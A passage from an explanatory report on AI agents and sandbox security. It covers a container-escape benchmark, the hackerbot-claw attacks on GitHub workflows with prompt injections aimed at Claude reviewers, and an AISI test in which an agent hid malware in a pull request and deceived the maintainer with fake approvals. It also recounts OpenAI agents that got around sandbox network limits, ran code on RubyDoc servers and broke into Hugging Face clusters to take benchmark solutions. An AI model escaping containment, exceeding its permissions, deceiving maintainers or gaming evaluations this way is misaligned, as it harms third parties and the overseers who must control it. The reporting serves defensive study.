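Humans found all of those flaws. The best published measurements of AI models' ability to escape a sandbox concern containers, the lighter form of isolation. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) presents a test with 18 tasks. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models.

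Each task puts the model in a container to which the researchers have added one documented weakness. Four of the weaknesses are in the software that manages groups of containers, eight are in the software or settings that run a single container, and six are in the kernel. The researchers let the model enter commands and tell it to escape, but they don't tell it what the weakness is. It succeeds only if it retrieves a hidden text from the machine running the container. That machine is itself a virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container is still confined. Nobody monitors the attempt or tries to stop it.

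Experts rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need. Tasks at levels 1 and 2 should take less than half an hour, while AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* estimates one to two hours for the hardest. Each model had five attempts at each task, or 90 in total, with a limit on tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

| Model | Token limit per attempt | Successful attempts |
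|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | about 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | about 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | about 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | about 64% |

Marchand and colleagues report the first five rates, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 8 to 10 percentage points on either side. The other four follow from their counts of failed attempts (14, 30, 31 and 32), assuming each model made all 90 attempts.

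In the original tests, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 40% of attempts at level 3, and no model solved anything at levels 4 or 5. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5, solved every task at least once. The sandbox crashed in all 14 of its failed attempts. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and end the agent's access.

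Part of the increase comes from the token limit, which was 40 times higher for the newer models. In the original tests, success rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens, so the older models would probably have done better with the higher limit too. Many of the original attempts cost about a dollar, so money was not much of an obstacle. Stronger models have appeared since, but Mythos Preview had already saturated the test, so it can't be used to measure much of their improvement.

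These rates are not the chance that an agent will escape from a given sandbox. It is easier to see why if the chance of escape is written as a product:

Pr[escape] = Pr[weakness present] × Pr[agent tries | weakness] × Pr[success | weakness and attempt]

The test fixes the first two terms at 1 and measures the third. If one container in 50 had a weakness like those in the test, and the agent always tried to escape, a model with a 49% success rate would have about a 1% chance of escaping from a randomly chosen container, and a model with an 84% rate would have about a 1.7% chance. If the operator reduced the share of weak containers to one in 500, the second model's chance would fall to about 0.17%. The one-in-50 figure is invented, but the example shows that configuration and patching can still matter more than the difference between these two models.

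It is hard to be sure that a container has no such weakness. While developing the test, Marchand and colleagues discovered that models had found four unintended ways out, which the researchers had to close. The public tasks use only documented weaknesses, so the results don't measure how often a model would find a new one.

Detonation systems like CAPE use virtual machines, and the test does not cover escapes from those. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that in August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped from an ordinary virtual machine when told to, but not from a purpose-built micro-VM.

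### AI agents and commercial detonation products

It is unclear whether an AI agent has ever gained a foothold through a commercial detonation product. In the PyPI incident, the credentials leaked from a package scanner, not from a product of this kind.

A lack of public reports would be weak evidence about whether agents have attacked these sandboxes. The flaws at FireEye and the antivirus vendors became known because outside researchers looked for them and published their findings. A vendor that discovers an intruder in its sandbox may have to tell the affected customers, but it has little reason to tell anyone else. If an agent's file ran in a guest virtual machine and reached nothing of value, the vendor would probably record it as one more malicious sample.

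An agent with an open internet connection may not need to escape its sandbox to act against outside systems. In July 2026, agents that AISI was testing acted against real targets on the internet. The software developer Simon Willison quotes AISI's explanation that internet access was a deliberate part of the test and "not due to sandbox escape".

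## Build and test pipelines

In the most serious run of that AISI test, an agent tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Five months earlier, an account that called itself an AI agent had attacked several open-source projects without needing a maintainer's approval, because their CI pipelines ran its code before a person had looked at it.

### What happens to a stranger's change

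All of these projects keep their code on GitHub, a site where developers store programs and work on them together. Strangers can't edit a project's repository (its store of code) directly, so they make a copy, called a fork, change the copy and open a pull request, which asks the project's maintainers to merge the change into the original.

GitHub's CI system, GitHub Actions, runs workflows, which are lists of steps that the project's developers write. Each workflow specifies the events that start it, such as a new pull request, a comment or a maintainer's change. According to *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026), GitHub then sends the workflow's jobs to a runner and gives secrets only to the jobs authorised to use them. The runner reports its logs and can write results back to the repository if the job's permissions allow.

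A job may hold several credentials. GitHub issues it a temporary token with either read-only or read-write access to the repository. The project can also store secrets, such as a key for publishing releases. Some projects store a personal access token, which acts for a whole account and can cover many repositories.

The usual trigger for a pull request from a fork gives the job a read-only token and none of the project's secrets. Malicious code in that job can waste computing time or fake a test result, but it can't change the project. Some tasks need more permissions, such as labelling a pull request or commenting on it. For these, GitHub offers the pull_request_target trigger, which gives the job the project's own permissions. By default, the job uses the project's own files, so the fork's code doesn't run. The basic error is to have such a job fetch and run the fork's code.

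| Whose code runs | Permissions of the job | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger's | Read-only, no secrets | An ordinary test of a proposed change |
| The project's | The project's own | An ordinary labelling or release job |
| The stranger's | The project's own | The stranger can act as the project |

Strangers can also put code in the names of their branches and files and in the titles of their pull requests. Some workflows paste that text into a command, and the runner may then execute part of it. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, who compares this to SQL injection, an old flaw in which a website pastes a visitor's input into a database query. Other workflows start when someone posts a certain comment, and don't check who posted it.

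*Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, an OpenSSF advisory (Robinson, 2026), lists these weaknesses as the ones hackerbot-claw was using at the time.

### The hackerbot-claw campaign

Someone created the GitHub account hackerbot-claw on 20 February 2026. Sharma's *hackerbot-claw* (2026) dates the account's campaign from 21 February to 2 March, while InfoQ gives 28 February as the end date. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* places most of the visible attacks within just over 37 hours, from 05:12 UTC on 27 February to 18:32 the next day. The account was presumably used to look for weak workflows in the days before that.

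| Repository | Outcome |
|---|---|
| awesome-go, a popular list of software for the Go language | Code ran, and a token with write access leaked |
| Akri, a cloud-computing project | Code ran |
| Trivy, Aqua Security's vulnerability scanner | Code ran, and an attacker took over the repository |
| datadog-iac-scanner, a Datadog security tool | Code ran, but did no damage |
| ai-discovery-agent, a Microsoft project | Code probably ran |
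| RustPython, a version of Python written in Rust | The injected text ran in part, then failed |
| platform, from Ambient Code | An AI reviewer refused the attacker's instructions |
| datadog-agent, Datadog's main monitoring program | An AI assistant refused the attacker's instructions |

Sharma's article covers the first seven and gives three different totals: code ran in at least four, code ran in at least six, and five were compromised. Sharma published it on 1 March and evidently added to it later, since it describes an attack from 2 March. The total of four probably dates from before the details about Trivy came out. Adding Trivy makes five, and adding RustPython's partial failure makes six. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026), an analysis by the company Pillar Security, counts only three confirmed cases out of six because it treats Datadog and Microsoft as unconfirmed and leaves out RustPython.

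Datadog has since confirmed, in *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper), that the attacker ran code in its pipeline, which brings the confirmed cases to four. Microsoft's is very likely the fifth, because a step that should have taken milliseconds took more than two and a half minutes. Five of seven is therefore a fair count of the repositories where the attack worked, but it isn't a success rate, because Hamsen and colleagues found activity in nine repositories and nobody outside knows how many the account examined and passed over.

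The incidents in the same total did very different amounts of harm. At awesome-go, the account opened six pull requests over 18 hours. The first four failed, and the last sent out a token that could change the code and merge pull requests. At Datadog, the workflow also had permission to write to the repository, and the attacker used it to add a branch with a harmless change. Datadog's rules for all its repositories stopped the workflow from altering the main branch or the release tags, and the workflow had no access to critical secrets.

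### The AI reviewers that refused

The attacker's instructions failed completely in two cases, both of which targeted an AI model. Ambient Code's workflow used Claude to review each pull request. Claude reads a file of project instructions before it starts, and the attacker replaced this file with one that told Claude to make an unauthorised change and post a false approval. This was a prompt injection, an attempt to slip instructions to a model in material it is only supposed to process. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the attempt, refused, and warned the maintainers not to merge. It also refused a subtler second version, in a review that took 89 seconds and cost $0.39.

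The attacker put instructions in two bug reports that Claude was sorting for Datadog's teams. One instruction was to label every open issue, and the other was to edit the file that determines who must review changes. Claude ignored both.

Sharma undervalues Datadog's repository rules by calling Claude's detection the only defence that held. Sharma also reports that Ambient Code had limited the reviewer to a few commands for reading and commenting, so Claude could not have used them to change the code even if it had been deceived.

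Four refusals are also weak evidence that a model is hard to deceive. Hamsen and colleagues cite test results in which an attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of at least one successful injection against Claude Opus 4.6, and a 40.7% chance against Sonnet 4.5. Against the smaller Haiku 4.5, the chance was 58.4% with 10 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the success rates per attempt would be about 0.24%, 0.52% and 8.4%. Even at Haiku's rate, a model would refuse four attempts in a row about 70% of the time.

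Letting an AI reviewer read strangers' text while it holds a powerful token is the same basic error as running strangers' code with that token, because the text can contain instructions that the agent follows. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched GitHub for hidden text aimed at AI agents and identified 43 attacks. Nineteen tried to steal the agent's secrets, 16 tried to make it do another task for the attacker, and eight tried to forge its verdict. More than half addressed a specific agent that the targeted project itself ran.

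### The takeover of Trivy

Trivy checks software for known vulnerabilities, and many other projects run it in their pipelines. BoostSecurity's scanner flagged a weakness in Trivy's workflows on 29 November 2025, three months before anyone exploited it.

The first known theft came from another account, MegaGame10418, which opened a pull request at 00:18 UTC on 27 February, about five hours before hackerbot-claw's campaign began. It closed the pull request a minute later, but the workflow still ran. Within ten minutes, the code had apparently sent out a personal access token belonging to aqua-bot, Aqua's account for automated work. *20 Days Later* (Proulx, 2026), a second BoostSecurity report, found that at least 33 workflows across Aqua's repositories used this token.

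hackerbot-claw attacked through the same weakness on 28 February, and the build logs show that its code ran. Nineteen minutes later, someone used aqua-bot's access to post a boastful message in Trivy's repository. The serious damage came the next day. Robert, who followed the affair on a personal blog, reports from the maintainers' audit logs that a script began deleting Trivy's past releases at 00:14 UTC on 1 March. Thirteen minutes later, the attacker renamed the repository and put an empty one in its place. The attacker also published a malicious version of Trivy's extension for code editors. According to Cohen, it started AI coding assistants on developers' computers and used them to collect credentials.

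Early reports blamed hackerbot-claw for all of this. One of Trivy's maintainers also thought at first that the two accounts probably belonged to the same attacker. The security researcher Rami McCarthy now marks the claim that hackerbot-claw compromised Trivy as false in his running record, *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (ramimac, 2026). He quotes Aqua, which found in its later post-mortem that hackerbot-claw's software and behaviour differed from the rest of the activity.

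The post-mortem is probably more reliable, since Aqua wrote it after a longer investigation. But Proulx points out that aqua-bot created branches with the same unusual emoji name that hackerbot-claw used elsewhere, so whoever ran hackerbot-claw seems to have had the token too, either from a separate theft or through some connection with the first thief. Trivy belongs in the count of repositories where hackerbot-claw's code ran, but the takeover is poor evidence of what an AI agent can do.

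### Was hackerbot-claw autonomous?

The account described itself as an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5" and asked for cryptocurrency donations. Nobody has published records of the model's activity that would confirm this description.

Some evidence suggests that the account was largely automated. Its public pages described an index of 9 classes of weakness with 47 sub-patterns. Cohen also found the account's automation pipelines and a scoreboard in public view. BoostSecurity says the attacker used OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents. At Datadog, the account triggered the vulnerable workflow 17 seconds after opening its first pull request and 15 seconds after its second.

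A conventional script could have been that fast, but it would have had more trouble adapting to each project. The account used a different method of attack on almost every target, and its bug reports to Datadog referred to particular defences in the instructions Datadog had given Claude. This looks like the work of a language model that had read each project's files. The account also tried to make a nonexistent Datadog team responsible for reviewing changes, a mistake that a careful person might have caught.

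None of this shows who chose the targets or whether a person approved each step. A person must at least have set up the agent, and the donation addresses suggest that someone hoped to profit. Cohen's summary calls the account "autonomous or semi-autonomous", and the evidence doesn't support a much more specific description. The account's own statement is the only evidence of which model it used. Attacking weak workflows was evidently the agent's assigned job, unlike in the AISI case.

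### Attacks by people through the same tools

Attackers had been targeting build and security tools for some time. In the following cases, they reached their victims through a component the victims already trusted, so they did not need to open a pull request on each victim's repository.

| Case | Trusted component | Scale | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| tj-actions, March 2025 | A ready-made workflow step that lists changed files | More than 23,000 repositories used it | The maintainers restored clean versions, and users replaced exposed secrets |
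| CodeRabbit, disclosed August 2025 | A code-review service with write access to its customers' code | About one million repositories within reach | The company replaced its keys and moved the faulty tool into a sandbox |
| Shai-Hulud, from September 2025 | Packages by established npm authors | More than 500 packages in the first wave | npm removed the infected versions, and authors replaced their tokens |
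| Trivy, March 2026 | A security scanner and the workflow steps that install and run it | More than 10,000 workflows used the main step | Aqua removed the malicious versions and revoked credentials |

Workflows often use ready-made steps that other people maintain, which GitHub calls actions. A workflow usually refers to an action by a version tag, a label that the action's maintainers can move to different code. In the tj-actions attack, an attacker moved the tags of a widely used action to code that printed secrets in the build logs, which anyone can read in a public project. According to the security company ARMO, the main weaknesses in that attack reappeared almost unchanged at Trivy a year later.

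CodeRabbit is a service that reviews pull requests with AI models and conventional analysis tools. Researchers at the security company Kudelski found that one of those tools would run code from a pull request, and that it ran outside CodeRabbit's usual sandbox. The machine held the key that CodeRabbit used to access its customers' repositories, so untrusted code could again reach privileged credentials, in this case for about a million repositories. The researchers reported the flaw privately, and CodeRabbit fixed it months before they described it publicly.

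Shai-Hulud was a worm, malware that spreads by itself. When a developer installed an infected npm package, the worm searched the computer for credentials. If it found one that allowed publishing, it added itself to the developer's own packages. Once people had written it, the worm needed no further instructions to spread and no language model to choose its next victim.

The second Trivy attack followed an incomplete clean-up of the first. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) says that the company replaced its credentials after disclosing the first incident on 1 March, but that some old ones still worked. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* explains that if the owner does not revoke all the old credentials at once, an attacker can use one that still works to copy the new ones. The timing also suggests that the attacker held more than one credential early on, because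 Proulx found signs that aqua-bot's stolen token had stopped working on 28 February, the day before the mass deletion.

On 19 March, the attacker moved 76 of the 77 version tags of Aqua's main Trivy action to malicious code (Proulx counts 75 of 76) and published a malicious release of Trivy itself. The code in the action stole credentials before running the real scan, so users saw the results they expected. Aqua says its team contained the attack in about three hours, but its own table lists the action as exposed for almost twelve. On 22 March, the attacker published more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. Robert complains that Aqua took until 1 April to give a full technical account and never said how many credentials it had missed.

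The stolen credentials led to further attacks, including the malicious LiteLLM releases in the same month. Users had to replace every secret that the affected jobs could read. Aqua also advised them to refer to actions by the fingerprint of an exact version, because nobody can make that fingerprint point to different code.

The evidence suggests that people, rather than an AI agent, carried out this attack. The malware contained the name of TeamPCP, a criminal group. Aqua considers the attribution plausible but notes that the name could be a false trail. Flare's *Unmasking TeamPCP, King of Software Supply Chain Attacks* repeats the group's description of itself as a loose collection of teenagers and young adults. ramimac lists two alleged members as arrested in August 2026. The attackers may well have used AI tools, as many programmers do.

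### The AISI test and the maintainer who refused

In its July test, AISI instead gave the agents a cyber range, a simulated company network that they were supposed to break into. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models between 25 and 28 July 2026. In 10 of the runs, the agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

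The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warns against reading the counts of 17 and two as rates. AISI's figures do allow a comparison by run. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). But the runs weren't independent, because some agents found and used accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left on GitHub. AISI also found that the task instructions in some runs wrongly prohibited the intended way in.

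The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. Mythos 5 searched the internet for words connected with the fictional network and found two real developers who had nothing to do with it. According to Gooding in *UK Cyber Test*, the agent believed that a machine inside the exercise would automatically download an update of one developer's software, and that it could get into the machine by adding malicious code to that software. This was wrong, because the software had no connection with the exercise.

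The agent opened a pull request that fixed a real bug and also contained hidden malware. It had designed the malware to stay inactive in the project's CI pipeline, where someone might have noticed it, so the agent needed the maintainer to merge the change. If the maintainer had merged it, the malware could have reached everyone who worked on the project, and the release workflow would have built it into the installers for ordinary users.

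A bystander on GitHub disrupted this. They were suspicious of instructions the agent had posted in a related bug report, so they ran the code in an isolated container and then publicly warned the maintainer. The agent could briefly run commands inside that container, but it did not escape or find any credentials.

The agent denied the accusation and replaced the malware with a new version. It then used a second account to pose as an independent user who had reviewed the change and found it safe. It also sent files and messages under invented names to press for a merge. Gooding adds that it planted hidden instructions for other people's coding agents and edited its earlier posts to make the malware look like an accident. The maintainer concluded that the change contained malware and closed the pull request.

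Human review stopped an unusually persistent attempt here, but it was a weak barrier. Much depended on a stranger who had no duty to look and who took the precaution of using a container. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance. Maintainers often judge a contribution partly by who else has approved it, and the agent could produce such approval at any time. It could not hide the code as easily, because anyone could read and test it.

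In another run, a technical barrier seems to have worked. A Mythos 5 agent published malicious Python code in repositories that GitHub's Dependabot service was checking for outdated components. Gooding reports that the code ran in at least 53 of GitHub's containers. AISI found no sign that the code had escaped the containers or compromised GitHub's systems. Dependabot ran untrusted code, as the leaking PyPI scanner had, but apparently exposed nothing that let the agent go further.

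### What was old and what was new

The weaknesses that hackerbot-claw used were old and well documented. OpenSSF had published advice on them in August 2024, and free tools could find many of them automatically. People carried out the most damaging attacks on pipelines, such as tj-actions and the second Trivy attack, and no known agent has done anything on that scale.

Attacks now take little effort to try. A project with a weak workflow could once hope that nobody skilled would bother to read it. An agent can read the workflows of thousands of small projects and write a separate attack for each, and its owner loses very little if an attempt fails. A scanner for weak workflows also can't find the kind of risk seen in the AISI case, where an agent spent a day and a half deceiving a real person, though the task did not require it and nobody had told it to.

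Human review could stop that agent because its plan depended on a merge. It would not have helped against most of the February attacks, because the vulnerable workflows ran the stranger's code before a maintainer could read it.

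## Services that process uploads: RubyDoc and Hugging Face

Like build systems, RubyDoc.info and Hugging Face run strangers' code before anyone has read it. RubyDoc.info generates documentation for packages on RubyGems, and Hugging Face opens uploaded datasets so visitors can view them in a browser. In 2026, AI agents ran their own code on machines behind both services, though neither exists to test software or catch malware.

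A documentation builder mostly reads code, collecting the comments that programmers write beside it and laying them out as web pages. But programmers sometimes want to document things the standard tool can't handle, so it lets them add extensions, which are programs. Similarly, a dataset previewer that supports preparation scripts has to run them. Both services therefore meet the same four conditions as a package scanner, though their operators may be less prepared for hostile code.

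### The flood of packages on RubyGems

Kitts and colleagues date the agents' first package on RubyGems to 5 May 2026. The mass uploads began on 11 May, when the security company Mend.io flagged more than 120 suspicious new packages. According to Mend.io's *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*, Maciej Mensfeld, who works for the company and belongs to the RubyGems security team, removed the first batch and looked into how one publisher could have uploaded so much so quickly. He found a flaw in how RubyGems handled accounts and wrote a fix, but the publisher used the flaw to create thousands of accounts before the fix went live.

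RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts on 12 May. According to SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations*, the maintainers wanted to tighten the limits on account creation and put a traffic filter in front of the site before reopening registration. They reopened it on 16 May. OODA Loop's brief of the same title adds that the attack did not compromise any existing packages. The agents uploaded five more packages on 26 and 27 May and another 83 on 18 June.

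In May, nobody understood what the packages were for. The security company Socket examined a group of them, which it named GemStuffer. According to The Hacker News' *GemStuffer Abuses 150+ RubyGems to Exfiltrate Scraped U.K. Council Portal Data* (2026), the scripts fetched pages from British local council websites, put them into new packages and published those on RubyGems, using the registry for storage. Few people had downloaded the packages, and Socket did not think their author meant to infect developers. The council pages were already public, so the effort looked pointless.

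The published counts vary enormously, partly because they cover different things.

| Who counted | Packages | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Mend.io | More than 120 | The first batch on 11 May |
| Socket | More than 150 | Packages in the GemStuffer group |
| RubyGems | More than 500 | Junk and malicious packages pushed in the attack, as first reported |
| Kitts and colleagues | More than 2,000 | Packages that agents submitted on 11 and 12 May |
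| Mend.io | Tens of thousands | Everything uploaded from the new accounts |

Mend.io's larger figure is hard to reconcile with the others. Its employee helped with the clean-up and could see more than outsiders could. But the company published its account before registration reopened, and it sells the monitoring product it credits with the discovery. Kitts and colleagues worked from public packages, so they may have missed some that RubyGems had already removed. "More than 2,000" is the safer figure, though the true total could be much higher.

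### Code execution on RubyDoc's servers

RubyDoc helps explain the council pages. Kitts and colleagues found that agents had used its documentation builds to run their own code. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) traces this to a design quirk that let a documentation build run scripts supplied by the package's author. A legitimate package might use such a script for an extension, but the agents used theirs to make an internet-connected machine open web pages for them.

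In a comment in its own code, one agent described the package as a malicious crawler that would use a RubyDoc worker to collect documents from January 2026 about Southwark, a London borough. "Malicious" is an odd word for collecting council papers, and it suggests that the agent knew RubyDoc's operators would object. We can't tell from one comment what the other agents understood.

Code execution during a build is a familiar kind of weakness, and blocking the build's outgoing connections is a familiar fix. This would have disrupted RubyDoc little, since a documentation build needs little beyond the package itself, and it would have prevented the agents' code from fetching anything from the web.

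On 12 May, according to Kitts and colleagues, the agents also tried to steal RubyGems users' API keys (credentials that programs use to act for an account) through a flaw that nobody had reported at the time. This attempt could have had much worse consequences. RubyGems later found and fixed the flaw independently. Its *Security advisory* (2026), published on 22 July, describes a caching error that could give one person's key to another for up to an hour. The error affected people who signed in with old versions of the RubyGems software, which still accounted for 18% of sign-ins through that software. Every version had the problem until December 2020.

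Anyone with a stolen key could have published a new version of the key owner's package, which users might then have installed. That would have been an ordinary supply-chain attack, whatever the agents wanted the key for. RubyGems found no sign of malicious use in its access logs and had received no reports of any, but the logs covered only a recent period, and the agents' attempt was ten weeks old by then. Kitts and colleagues don't know whether the attempt succeeded either.

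### The German wiki

A week before the RubyGems findings, three of the same researchers helped uncover another case. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) describes about 18,000 posts that AI agents had left on public websites, mostly on DSE wiki, a 25-year-old German-language wiki that had received 20 edits in the previous decade.

The agents used the wiki as a noticeboard. It published text and did not process uploads as RubyDoc does, but it matters here because it connects the RubyGems packages to OpenAI.

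The agents were working on timed research tasks, usually with five questions each. One agent believed it had 15 minutes and 44 seconds for the first question, followed by a break of 43 and a half minutes. It then had only 65 seconds for a later question. An agent that had to find an obscure statistic in about a minute could benefit greatly if another agent had already written the answer down. The researchers think that the agents had permission to read the web but not to write to it, and that they found a way to write using their read access.

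Agents first posted test edits on another public wiki on 11 May, the day the RubyGems flood began. They reached DSE wiki on 24 May and at first left lists of useful links, which a moderator cleaned up on 2 June. Activity jumped on 16 June, and *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports about 13,000 edits over the following week. The agents asked each other for answers and pooled their results. One noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made a backup whose name began with ZZZ.

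Some messages were more serious than shared answers. On 20 June, an agent posted a way around the network restrictions in OpenAI's sandbox, and 14 minutes later another agent reported that it had worked. The edits stopped on 22 June, the day after visitors from OpenAI-linked addresses first appeared, but resumed briefly on 1 and 2 July.

Von Arx and colleagues believe these agents were probably a different group from the ones that attacked Hugging Face. The harm to the wiki also differed, in that a volunteer had to delete thousands of posts, but nobody has reported that the agents took control of its server.

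### The evidence that the agents were OpenAI's

Kitts and colleagues attributed the RubyGems packages to OpenAI for three main reasons. Pangram, a tool for detecting AI-written text, classified the packages they tested as entirely AI-generated. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, 15 listed "oai" as their author, and one listed a contact address that began with "openai". The packages also resembled the work of the wiki agents.

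The first of these shows at most that a language model wrote the packages, and anyone with a subscription to a coding tool could have produced them. The names are better evidence, but someone who wanted to embarrass OpenAI could have typed them. That would have been a strange way to do it, since most of the names are strings of letters and numbers that look like throwaway tests, and nobody publicized them for four months.

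Willison finds the resemblance to the wiki agents the most convincing evidence, because OpenAI has confirmed that those agents were its own. The evidence is stronger for the packages uploaded in June than for some others, because the agents that uploaded them were accessing 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. Two unrelated groups would be unlikely to want the same 49 files in the same month.

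The May packages, which made up nearly all of the flood, requested different files, mostly British local government records. The Hacker News quotes the researchers as saying that these files were similar to the ones the wiki agents sought, and that the agents retrieved them by the same methods. For example, 1,397 packages, at most about two-thirds of those the researchers counted, mention a web-retrieval service that the wiki agents also used heavily. But the service is open to the public, so its use is weak evidence of a connection. The case for linking the May packages to the wiki agents depended mainly on the names, the timing and a general similarity.

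OpenAI then largely settled the matter with a statement, quoted in Muncaster's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* (2026), that "our agents used the RubyGems platform to access the internet" to retrieve public information for what it called benign tasks. The company promised to keep investigating as part of a wider review of what its agents did during training and evaluation.

This confirms whose agents they were and roughly what they were looking for. It does not mention RubyDoc or the attempt to steal keys, so those findings still depend on the researchers' reading of the packages. "Benign" fairly describes looking up council records, but it is a poor description of running code on someone else's server. The agents' uploads also led RubyGems to turn away every new user for four days.

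While the events were happening, Mensfeld of RubyGems called them a "major malicious attack" and said that most of the packages were aimed at RubyGems itself, which was a reasonable conclusion at the time. Mend.io went further and inferred from the consistent interest in British government sites that somebody had planned the campaign, perhaps as preparation for a later one. It now seems that there was no later campaign. The consistent interest in those sites came from the agents' similar assignments.

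Kitts and colleagues also spoke to RubyDoc, but its operators do not appear to have published their own account. Outsiders therefore don't know how many of its servers ran the agents' code or whether those servers held anything worth taking.

### From one dataset to several clusters at Hugging Face

Von Arx and colleagues put the number of agents that reached Hugging Face in July at about 700. The agents were working on cybersecurity tests at OpenAI and had got onto the internet through a flaw in an internal package server. They went to Hugging Face because they inferred that it might store material for those tests, including solutions.

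Hugging Face reconstructed the agents' actions from its own records. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, of which 7,677 (44%) fell on Saturday 11 July. The count starts with the agents' escape from OpenAI's sandbox, so it includes some actions from before they entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report adds what OpenAI could see of the agents' activity on its own side.

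On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. It checked that the accounts had write access and passed the credentials to other agents. Hugging Face normally lets users upload datasets, so at this point the agents had only the access of ordinary users, though under other people's names.

The next day, an agent uploaded a dataset that caused a processing worker to return some of its own files, including credentials for the production systems that run Hugging Face's live service. Later that day, the agent used another dataset to execute a command on the worker for the first time. Hugging Face attributes the intrusion to two weaknesses that let a dataset run code, one through the way the service loaded datasets and the other through a dataset's configuration.

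The agents eventually ran code on 41 workers. Once they had a dataset that worked on one, they could expect it to work on others with the same software. They sent further instructions to the workers through a public dataset on Hugging Face, and the workers left their results there. Allowing the workers to contact only Hugging Face's own platform would not have blocked this exchange unless the operator also restricted what they could read and write there.

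A worker had little value by itself, but its permissions gave access to other systems. On the evening of 11 July, an agent used them to gain full control of at least one production machine. Shortly before midnight, an agent used a compromised worker to obtain a credential for the tool that managed access to Hugging Face's clusters. The credential let the agent list about 54 clusters as possible destinations and inspect one with an administrator's view. Early on 12 July, agents started their own containers in two other connected clusters.

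OpenAI summarises this as going from a single worker to administrative and host-level access in multiple clusters in under 13 hours. The access differed between clusters. In the first, the agents had a read-only administrator's view. In the second, the container they started had access to the host machine's files and processes, so they could have changed almost anything on it. In the third, OpenAI reports only that they created a container. Any of this access would alarm an operator, though it does not amount to control of all 54 clusters.

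The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards. One GPT-5.6 agent also broke into a worker and obtained temporary credentials for the machine it ran on. The agent could read information about that machine, but its attempts to list the rest of the cluster and read the cluster's stored secrets were denied. Agents that got further used broader credentials they had found on other workers.

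Adrien Carreira, an engineer who helped write Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was mapping what it could do and being fairly cautious. That fits the record of what the agent left undamaged, but an intruder looking for something can do a lot of harm without breaking anything.

### What the agents took and what they left alone

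Hugging Face announced on 16 July that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It had not yet worked out whether this included data from customers or partners. OpenAI's later report gives a longer list:

- Four private repositories of Hugging Face's source code, which the agents downloaded.
- Rows from private datasets, including ten protected rows from a dataset for evaluating models.
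- A 16 MB private archive belonging to CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and a 731 MB CyberGym file from a user's account.
- Credentials for Hugging Face's private network, its accounts with several cloud providers, its code repositories and its internal messaging system.

The agents wanted the benchmark files, and most of the other things they took were a means of getting them. But the credentials were the most dangerous things they took, because each gave access to a system with its own contents. For example, the agents used the private-network credentials to get past the protection around Hugging Face's source code and take data they couldn't reach before.

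The agents also moved some of the private data through public repositories. One agent encrypted the 16 MB archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. OpenAI says that archive and some of the stolen secrets were encrypted, but doesn't say whether the agents encrypted the other private data they put in public repositories. If they didn't, anyone who found that data could have copied it.

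Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site). It also checked its own published packages and container images (the files used to start containers) and found them clean. For the wider public, this was the most important question because other companies build products on models they download from Hugging Face, so a poisoned model or package could have spread the damage far beyond one firm.

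On 13 July, the agents changed one of Hugging Face's private source repositories, opened a draft pull request and triggered its CI pipeline, which ran code that sent a signal to the outside. According to OpenAI, the pull request was never merged, and the change did not reach a release or the live service. Hugging Face made its finding only three days later, while it was still investigating, but OpenAI's longer inquiry gives no reason to doubt it.

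Hugging Face closed the two routes by which datasets could run code, which would have blocked the agents' way in. It also rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and tightened the rules on which containers may start in its clusters. The tighter rules matter if somebody finds another way in, because the agents had expanded their access partly by starting containers with far more privileges than a dataset preview needs.

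### Why the damage differed

In both cases, strangers' code ran on a worker whose operator had meant it to do a dull job. The results were very different.

| | RubyDoc | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
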